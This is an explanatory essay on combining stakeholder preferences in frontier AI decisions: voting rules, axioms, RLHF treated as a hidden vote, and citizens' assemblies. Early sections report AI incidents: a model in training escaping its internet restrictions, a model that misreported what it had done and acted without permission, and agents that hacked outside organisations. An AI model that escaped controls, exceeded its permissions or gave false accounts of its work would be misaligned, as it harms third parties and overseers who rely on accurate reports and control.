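# Combining the preferences of developers, users, the public and future generations in frontier AI decisions

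## Frontier AI decisions, the people they affect and who decides now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI decision is a choice about whether, when or how to train, release, restrict or delay such a model, or about the rules it follows. At the end of 2026, a few companies, and occasionally a government, make these choices. The choices also affect people who never use the models and people who do not exist yet, and those affected disagree about what they want. Political theorists, economists, computer scientists and the companies have proposed ways of combining all these preferences into one decision.

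### The kinds of decision

The first large stage of building a model is pretraining, when the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Companies schedule these runs weeks or months ahead but can stop them quickly. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training of its strongest models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a research workload within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Companies can resume a stopped run, but a finished one is harder to undo because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) now exist and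 someone may steal them.

Developers also set risk thresholds, which fix in advance how dangerous a model may become before extra precautions apply. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability could create new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. The company that writes such a framework can also rewrite it. OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said that it was tightening its safeguards, and the new text may be stricter. But a threshold constrains a company less if the company can change it when a model reaches it.

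Decisions to release or restrict a model take days or weeks, occasionally less. In February 2025 safety staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company ran tests for almost a week, concluded that the model was less capable than staff had feared, and released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and, by Anthropic's account in Tech Brew's *a not so fabled hitch*, gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Because the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company cut off access for everyone. The government relented about two weeks later and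 access returned (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A developer can withdraw and restore a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights it has published or undo what people did with a model in the meantime.

Slowing development is a decision about the pace of the whole field. A single company can slow down overnight, but an agreement among companies or states takes at least months, partly because rivals first want assurance that the others will slow down too. Companies or states that slow down can speed up again, though they may not regain a lost lead. Going too fast for safety work to keep up could be an irreversible mistake.

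Finally, companies write the rules of model behaviour, including what a model refuses to do, when it should ask permission and how frank it must be. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Revisions come months apart, and the text is easy to change back. But a new wording may have little effect until the company has trained a model on it, and by then a great many people will have lived with the old behaviour.

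These speeds limit who could take part. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A ballot or public meeting can't be held in 90 minutes. But a slower body could set a threshold beforehand, so that whoever must act in that time applies a rule that others have agreed on.

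### Two decisions from late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will postpone it again if the safety work is not good enough by then. The company also said that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks a real concession because American developers are rarely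 more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, but Anthropic alone chose the delay. The sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is done. The newsletter still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei would probably accept part of the criticism, since he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The commentator thezvi quotes that passage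 with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October, in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks unaided. In tests, however, it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools where that might be unsafe. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping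 it from giving up lazily at the first difficulty. Making that trade-off requires a judgement about values as well as engineering. OpenAI made it on behalf of people who could reasonably disagree, such as a user with a deadline and a stranger whose server the model might break into.

It did so through its own procedures. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outsiders can use it. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The day after the company dropped the model, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed an accord that endorses much the same design for the whole industry: internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord created no new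 regulatory requirements, and Trump said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Both companies chose caution, but the same arrangements would have let them choose the opposite. The June order remains the clearest case in 2026 of an outsider overruling a company.

### Four groups of stakeholders

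A stakeholder is anyone affected by a decision, including people who do not use AI. Four groups recur in the proposals, and they overlap. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, is also a user and a member of the public.

Developers are the companies, their staff and their investors. They stand to gain revenue, prestige and a lead over competitors, and to lose all of these by waiting. Anthropic has had public shareholders to satisfy since its listing in November, which raised $81 billion. Developers say more publicly about what they want than the other three groups do, in essays, policies and testimony, and their conduct offers a partial check on what they say. They do not all want the same thing. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by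 the Yale political scientist and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Even people who favour "pacing" mean different things by it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, collects exchanges in which one participant thinks that most signatories of a letter on the subject want better chatbots, doctors and science without superintelligence in 2027. Another replies that many of them expect a far stranger world soon and want it to come only slightly later.

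Users gain from more capable and cheaper models, and they are the first to lose out when a model is restricted, as Anthropic's customers were in June. They are also the people a deceptive model would mislead. Companies know a good deal about users from sales, usage and complaints. But that evidence covers only choices among the products on offer, and companies can learn little from it about what risks users would accept on behalf of others.

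The affected public is everyone else alive. They may share in the cures and economic growth that developers expect, and may lose jobs or security. Some have already been exposed to the risks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, one of several such cases reported in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mint, many of the known incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. A procedure that consulted people only about releases would therefore have missed them. Surveys give a rough idea of what the public wants. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but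 that they agree much less on what should come first or whom to trust with it. A company cannot learn from such answers whether to postpone a training run by six weeks, and Americans are a small part of the people affected.

Future generations would live with the effects of these decisions the longest. They would inherit the medical advances, and also any catastrophe or irreversible concentration of power. Nobody can ask them what they want. People today can infer some of their preferences from interests that almost everyone has, such as health, freedom and the ability to change course, but can only guess at others, such as whether people in 2126 would have wanted faster cures for their great-grandparents at some added risk to themselves.

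### The basic terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of the options. For example, a nurse might rank delaying a model above releasing it today. *Standing* is the right to have one's preferences counted in a decision. If only subscribers may vote on a release, a hospital patient who has never used the model has no standing.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice, and the choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose 100 people must choose between releasing a model now, delaying it and cancelling it. Forty rank release first, then delay, then cancellation. Thirty-five rank cancellation first, then delay, then release. The other 25 rank delay first and release last. If everyone votes for their favourite, release wins with 40 votes. If they vote on the options in pairs, delay wins, beating release by 60 to 40 and cancellation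 by 65 to 35. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules and of which properties a single rule can combine.

*Deliberation* is structured discussion in which people consider information and arguments before stating a final view, as in a jury room. *Sortition* means choosing the members of a body by lottery, usually balanced to match the population. For example, organisers might draw 100 residents so that each age group and region is represented in proportion to its size. In a citizens' assembly, members chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

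*Legitimacy* is the hardest of these words to define. Roughly, a decision is legitimate when people who dislike it still have good reason to accept it because of who made it and how. For example, a voter whose party loses a fair election normally accepts the new government.

### Three problems of time

People value the future differently. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit one period later is worth compared with the same benefit now. A harm fifty years away counts for about 61% of the same harm today with a yearly factor of 0.99, and about 8% with a factor of 0.95. Two people who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about releasing it because they discount the future differently.

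Decisions also come in a series. Between June and November 2026, the US government restricted two models and then relented, OpenAI paused training and dropped a release, and Anthropic postponed a run. If 60% of a population always favoured speed and 40% always favoured caution, the cautious side would lose every majority vote. Whether it deserves to win some of the time becomes a question only when the decisions are considered together.

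Preferences and populations change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By September 2026 he favoured slowing it, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. If one of the best-informed people in the field can change his mind within three years, a ballot from 2023 would be a poor guide to what people want now. The electorate also changes as some voters die and others come of age, so rules written today will govern many people who had no part in writing them.

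### Four positions

Supporters of explicit voting rules want to collect people's preferences and combine them into a decision using a published rule. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would ask people chosen by lottery, after they have heard the evidence and debated it. Landemore and Tang want such an assembly to represent all of humanity, independently of companies and national governments. Others would leave the decisions with developers and elected governments, provided they consult the public first, whether through the companies' own exercises or in the making of AI laws. Still others hold that future generations need separate representatives with a defined role in these decisions.

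## The case for explicit voting rules

Companies already combine many people's preferences when they train a model. In the most common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and a program turns their choices into a single score for each answer. Some procedure has to settle the workers' disagreements, and often nobody has chosen it deliberately. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that aligning any system whose decisions affect more than one person is a problem of social choice, and that the standard method largely sidesteps this problem. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, likewise argue that many machine learning systems, from auctions to chatbots, contain voting rules that nobody has examined as such. Social choice theorists conclude that developers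 should state the rule they use so that other people can test it.

The argument is a little weaker for release decisions. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, its staff made a judgement on behalf of users and the public rather than counting what those people wanted. For such decisions, the theorists are asking for something new. They can still point out that a safety committee needs a way to act when its members disagree, and that majority vote and consensus are both voting rules with known faults.

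In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), written after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues asked whose feedback a developer should collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They proposed that during training a jury, rather than one worker, would rank each set of answers, and an explicit formula would merge the jury's rankings before training continued. In a more radical version, a program would predict how many different kinds of people would rate each possible answer, and would hold a simulated vote among them every time a user asked something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) later listed voting-like ways of handling disagreement as a key direction for research.

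### How the choice of rule decides the result

In the earlier example of 100 people, one option won under plurality and another won the pairwise votes. A runoff can produce a third winner. Suppose the 100 must choose between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it only to vetted customers, and delaying it. Forty rank full release first, then restricted release, then delay. Thirty-five rank delay first, then restricted release, then full release. The other 25 rank restricted release first, then delay, then full release.

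| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first places wins | Full release 40, delay 35, restricted release 25 | Full release |
| Runoff: drop the option with the fewest first places, then compare the other two | Delay 60, full release 40 | Delay |
| Pairwise majority: compare the options two at a time | Restricted release beats full release 60–40 and delay 65–35 | Restricted release |
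| Borda: two points for a first place, one for a second | Restricted release 125, delay 95, full release 80 | Restricted release |

People's preferences are the same in every row. Restricted release has a good claim to be the fair result, since a majority prefers it to each alternative. But only a quarter of these people rank it first, and someone who thinks a risky decision needs enthusiastic support could reasonably object. Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the ballots is in effect picking the result, which is a good practical reason to publish the rule beforehand.

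### Testing a system against axioms

Theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have whatever people's preferences are. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI systems. It represents a system as f(X, P1, ..., Pn) = Y, where X is the input, such as a user's question, P1 to Pn are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. When X is fixed, f is a voting rule in the technical sense, because it takes in preferences and returns one outcome.

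In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on what to study. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want prominence for themselves. When a pupil who likes video games asks for advice, the chatbot lists three computer science degrees, and one can then assess how well that answer treats each of the ten stakeholders. The company that controls the chatbot is not counted as a stakeholder, because it decides what f is. Excluding the company simplifies the mathematics, but in a release decision the developer has strong preferences of its own, and excluding it from the count also lets it make the final decision.

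Bachmann and colleagues look for collective decisions throughout a system's life. Before development, stakeholders could decide whether anyone should build the system for a given purpose and what standards it must meet. They could then help choose the training data, its labels, the type of model, the training objectives and the principles the model learns. When the system is ready, someone has to decide whether it meets those standards, which may require another vote if the test results are ambiguous. Many of these choices correspond to problems that theorists have already studied. For example, writing a constitution for a model resembles electing a committee, with principles as the candidates. There is no time for votes once the model is in use, so people have to settle the principles in advance.

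Bachmann and colleagues assume for now that each use of a general-purpose system needs a separate authorisation. This assumption fits frontier AI badly because a frontier model has far more uses than anyone could vote on. A real vote would have to cover broad categories of use, or the release as a whole.

Anonymity, the most basic of their axioms, requires the output to stay the same if two people swap their stated preferences. It is less attractive for frontier AI decisions than in a general election, because a system that ignores everybody satisfies it and because it forbids giving extra weight to people with more at stake.

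A voting rule satisfies participation if nobody gets a worse outcome by voting than by abstaining. Some familiar rules fail this test, including the runoff above. Delay wins that runoff, which is the worst result for the 40 people who want full release. If 16 of them had abstained, full release would have had only 24 first places and been eliminated. The other 24 would then have backed restricted release, which would have beaten delay by 49 to 35, a result the 16 prefer.

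Unanimity means the system never returns an output if everyone prefers another available output. Pareto efficiency is slightly stricter, since it also excludes an output when some people prefer another and the rest are indifferent. Neither guarantees fairness. An outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for 99 others can still be Pareto efficient, because any change would make that one person worse off.

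Nobody can prove that a large AI system always satisfies an axiom, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations. To test participation, an auditor would run the system on many inputs, with and without each stakeholder's preferences, and record how often stating them made that stakeholder worse off. For unanimity and Pareto efficiency, the auditor cannot search every possible output but can, as a shortcut, compare the system's output with the one it gives when it receives no stakeholder preferences. If everyone prefers the output given without preferences, the consultation has made things worse. These counts depend heavily on the choice of test cases, and good benchmarks still need to be built.

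*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) makes counts of this kind. It considers which options a society should consent to, and leaves the final choice among those to someone else. This would suit rules of model behaviour, where the public could draw the boundary and the developer could choose within it. One of the paper's five datasets has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a rule permitting every answer that at least half the people accepted let through an answer that a minority should have been able to block, if each group has a veto over a share of the options proportional to its size. In 52 cases, a rule that only protected minorities permitted an answer that fewer than half accepted.

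Their preferred rule avoided both faults in all five datasets. It makes a group's power to block an option depend on how many people accept that option. With four answers to choose from, 21 people who all reject the same answer and rank it last can block it even if the other 79 accept it, but 20 people cannot if the other 80 accept it. If each of the 100 people in the release example rejected only their last choice, the rule would exclude full release and delay, and permit restricted release. If people rejected more than their last choice, though, all three options could fail. The outcome would then depend on the default, which for a finished model is currently whatever its developer decides.

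### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the release example, one option beat each of the others, but this does not always happen. Suppose the 35 people who favour delay come to believe that a restricted release would hand a powerful tool to a privileged few. They still prefer delay, but now rank full release second and restricted release last. Nobody else changes their mind. Full release now beats restricted release by 75 to 25, restricted release beats delay by 65 to 35, and delay beats full release by 60 to 40. Whatever the group chooses, a majority would prefer something else. Theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Bachmann and colleagues also discuss a majority axiom, under which a system should not return an output if most people prefer another available one. No output could satisfy this axiom with these preferences.

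The order of the Borda totals changes too. Delay was ahead of full release by 95 points to 80, but full release is now ahead by 115 to 95, even though nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings must have some such defect. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, who each rank them. Arrow asked for a procedure that meets four conditions:

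- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Whether the collective ranking puts A above B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Arrow's theorem is that only a dictatorship meets all four. Whenever the dictator prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B, whatever everyone else wants.

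The usual response, which Conitzer and colleagues share, is to relax the last condition and let views about other options make some difference, as they do in a Borda count. Many rules then become available, and they can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and a cycle, in which a Borda count, a runoff and a method that discards the narrowest majority each elect a different option. Arrow's theorem is therefore not a reason to abandon voting, but choosing a rule also means choosing which fault to accept.

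The theorem applies only loosely to model training, which uses numerical scores. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes this but argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral. It proposes training models to suit each user. That could work for matters of style, such as how many caveats an answer includes. It cannot settle whether to release a model, because the release also affects people who wanted a delay.

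### Medians for risk thresholds

Majorities cannot form a cycle when the options are numbers on a line and each person has a favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences over risk thresholds may well follow this pattern. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies' present capability thresholds often lack a safety margin, and methods for judging total risk remain underdeveloped. Bachmann and colleagues suggest asking stakeholders for their thresholds and using a procedure based on the median, the middle answer.

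Suppose five people each state the highest chance of a serious accident that they would accept in return for a model's release. Their answers are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The mean is about 3.2 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. If the last person says 90 instead of 10, the mean rises to about 19.2 per cent, but the median is still 1. That person could bring the mean to exactly the 10 per cent they want by answering 43.89. Exaggerating would not help them under the median, because they could move it only by answering below 1, which would take it further from what they want.

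Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward people for misstating their preferences, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, people have no reason to lie if the system follows the wishes of one person chosen by lottery, but the outcome then depends entirely on who is chosen.

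Under the median rule, one of the five people would face ten times the risk they were willing to accept, and another would face a hundred times. The result would have been the same if both had said zero. A society that wanted to give its cautious members more influence could use the second-lowest answer instead, which is just as hard to manipulate and would set the threshold at 0.1 per cent. It would also need to choose which risks to measure, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for choosing the measures and the thresholds together.

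Sometimes no single version of a model meets everyone's threshold. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) suggests a mixture, for instance sending 90 per cent of requests to a high-performance but riskier model and 10 per cent to a more robust one. This may satisfy people who care about average error rates, but it does much less for anyone who fears a single catastrophe.

### Human feedback as a hidden vote

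The best evidence that unstated rules matter comes from the ordinary training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer, so that the scores predict the workers' choices. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

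*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains why the procedure resembles a Borda count. If workers have compared every pair of answers many times and each answer can have any score, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate against the others equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their average win rate, which is the Borda order. Under the 100 people's original preferences, restricted release would win 62.5 per cent of its comparisons, delay 47.5 per cent and full release 40 per cent.

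Answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable tend to do well under a Borda count. Many people would want that from a chatbot, though critics complain that it favours the bland. A Borda count can also reject a majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, while the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats blue by 7 points to 6.

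Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce conflicting judgements to the majority's choice before training. This changes the rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so blue now wins.

Near-duplicate options can also change the result of a Borda count. Suppose 60 people prefer delay to release and 40 prefer release to delay. Somebody adds a third option, an identical release with an uglier logo, which everyone likes slightly less than the original release. The original now gets 140 Borda points and delay gets 120, so release wins even though 60 of the 100 people prefer delay. Chatbots can phrase one answer in many ways, so near-duplicates are common in training data. Researchers can give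 less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but they have to decide what counts as a resemblance. In a vote on releases, whoever drew up the list of options could add near-duplicates to influence the result.

Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the answers instead of giving each answer a separate score. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues, from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), about reward models that add up weighted features. Such a model can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other, because the weights have to fit all the comparisons at once and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong. Standard voting rules do not fail in this way. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in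 commercial models.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 people rate answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 0.4, while 40 people rate A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they like better, A wins by 60 to 40. But the average rating is 0.30 for A and 0.64 for B, so the better answer's average is about 2.1 times the winner's. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the worst possible value of this ratio the distortion of a training method.

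In practice people waver between answers they like almost equally, which helps because it shows that their preference is weak. Gölz and colleagues use a number, β, to represent how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If β is 5, the 60 mild supporters of A choose it only about 62 per cent of the time and B wins overall, whereas if β is 50, they choose it 99 per cent of the time and A wins.

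When each person makes only one comparison and β is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. Ordinary human feedback training has a worst-case distortion of at least about β. When developers also keep the new model close to the original, as they normally do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs to compare it has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the worst case at about β/2 in all these settings. A typical training run may do far better than these worst cases.

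Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. Given the cyclic preferences about release, it would choose at random between full release (30 per cent probability), restricted release (20 per cent) and delay (50 per cent). A chatbot that answers the same contested question thousands of times a day can vary its answers in this way, but a company releases a given model only once, and few people would accept a random draw as its reason for doing so.

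It may be simpler to ask people more questions. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is bitterly divided, but according to Halpern and colleagues, two per person can under fairly mild conditions.

Training still differs from an election, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses how the differences affect the meaning of the classic theorems. Developers see only a few of the endless possible answers and ask only a few of the people affected, and the chatbot's behavior ultimately matters, whatever scores the reward model gives. The theorems are good evidence that an unexamined rule can go badly wrong. There is less evidence about how much harm such rules do in today's models, and less still about the harm they do in release decisions.

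### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the target of AI alignment at all. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so what they tell a survey or a labelling company is only a clue to what they care about. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, though some of them might also think it wrong. If most labellers fail to notice antisemitic tropes, even an accurate count of their judgements will produce a harmful chatbot. Tan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compare all people's preferences on one scale, and they fear that a single system built to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would concentrate immense power. They propose that stakeholders negotiate norms for each role AI plays and justify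 them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

Social choice theorists can accept much of this, since it concerns what to ask people. People can vote on principles as easily as on answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. Raters would say how well an answer satisfies each principle, and a rule would combine the ratings. Tan and colleagues also rely on voting rules of a sort. They consider giving copyright holders a veto over the majority, or giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection, and they list social choice among the tools their approach will need.

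It is harder to say what should happen when the negotiations fail. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, and that groups could run separate systems if these have little effect on outsiders. But frontier AI decisions affect nearly everyone, and Tan and colleagues say that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects on others are large. Somebody would also have to judge what people would have agreed on, and today that would usually be the developer. A company with a finished model needs to know what to do if half the stakeholders say yes and half say no. Any answer amounts to an aggregation rule, including waiting until everyone consents.

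The objection is stronger against polls that collect first reactions and present the total as the will of the people. A ranking of full release, restricted release and delay means little if the respondent does not know what the model can do or who would have access under the restrictions. Bachmann and colleagues accept this and expect some votes to need councils or similar bodies where people can learn about the subject and argue before stating their preferences.

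## The case for citizens' assemblies

Most people will answer a survey question even if they have never thought about the subject. If a pollster asks whether a company should restrict a new model to vetted customers, the answer may depend on the question's wording or on recent news. Supporters of citizens' assemblies think such answers are not considered enough to settle frontier AI decisions, and would rather ask people who have had time to study the issue.

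A sensible voter has little reason to spend a week learning how developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, because one vote among millions has almost no influence on the result. Each member of a 40-person assembly has a fortieth of the vote, and so a much better reason to learn. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, adds that people in a deliberation are expected to meet as moral equals, give reasons for their beliefs and stay open to changing their minds.

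A lottery also reaches people who would never come to a public meeting. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues that the resulting mix of experience produces recommendations that match the public's preferences more closely and that people are more likely to accept. It cites almost 600 local and national precedents over 20 years, documented by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Assemblies are also attractive because they can be independent of developers. Landemore and Tang, who now want a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, doubt that evaluators engaged by developers and applying the developers' own thresholds could reassure a rival.

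### How an assembly works

In 2026 Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, held an assembly on how its own government should use AI, run by the non-profit Civic Genius. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, reports that Civic Genius staff posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services to reach people without a permanent address. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how a computer program then drew 40 people in a stratified lottery, balanced to match the county's population. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours' work. Thirty-two of the 40 came on the first day, and 29 stayed to the end.

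Members spent the first of three weekends learning. They questioned university researchers, lawyers and people from technology companies, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). They also studied a list of the AI tools the county already had, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. The list surprised some members, and one wondered aloud why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

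Most of the discussion took place in small groups with changing membership. On the second weekend members acted out scenes, such as one in which a caller reported a heart attack and an AI operator failed to recognise the urgency. They then wrote proposals, pinned them to the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any system with an audited error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred a limit of 5 per cent.

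On the last weekend, members edited the proposals and voted anonymously by phone. Recommendations needed 80 per cent support to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a new board to oversee the county's systems. Several dozen other proposals won a majority but missed 80 per cent, and the final report listed them as having "broad support". One of these was that AI should assist employees without replacing whole departments. It got 79 per cent, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

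An 80 per cent threshold makes the recommendations hard to dismiss as the work of a narrow majority, but it lets six people out of 29 block any of them. For a frontier model, the threshold's effect would depend heavily on whether the assembly needed 80 per cent to approve a release or to stop one.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Fishkin devised a related method, deliberative polling, in the 1980s. Organisers survey a representative sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The aim, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Participants write no joint text, and they don't vote because, as Democracy Journal puts it, "no political authority is waiting for their judgment". This makes it easier to include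 hundreds of people, and nobody has to compromise over wording. But someone else must turn the survey results into a decision.

In earlier polls, average opinion often shifted substantially and participants became more knowledgeable. The polls could also reduce polarisation over complicated policies, though less so where people held a position mainly to signal their identity. AI may therefore be a suitable subject for now. Civic Genius's director told Barrett and Greene that opinions in Snohomish did not divide along party lines because the parties had not yet taken clear positions.

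The most detailed results on AI come from a forum that Meta held with Stanford in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys before and after the weekend but did not join the discussions. The participants met by video in 166 small groups, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

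One of the clearest changes concerned whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. Among the American participants, support fell from 44 to 34 per cent after the forum, and opposition rose from 36 to 52 per cent. Their average rating of the idea fell by almost one point out of 10. The control group's rating also fell, by about 0.4, so the forum accounts for a drop of about 0.6. Support for using past conversations if users know about it and can delete them rose from 67 to 78 per cent.

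Most views moved less. Chang and colleagues compare the participants' changes with those of the control group on 36 measures in each of four countries, or 144 comparisons in all. Thirty show a statistically significant difference; chance alone would produce about seven. The forum clearly changed some opinions, but on most questions a good ordinary survey would have given a similar average. Chang and colleagues reply that a view people still hold after hearing the counterarguments is also worth knowing. Many participants also began with no view. For example, the share of German participants who did not know whether entertainment chatbots should be unpredictable and edgy fell from 19 to 5 per cent.

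Meta's next forum, in October 2024, brought together 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Participants preferred agents to remember their past behaviour only if they opted in, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. The forum also made people more curious about AI, and the share of Turkish participants who had used it rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent.

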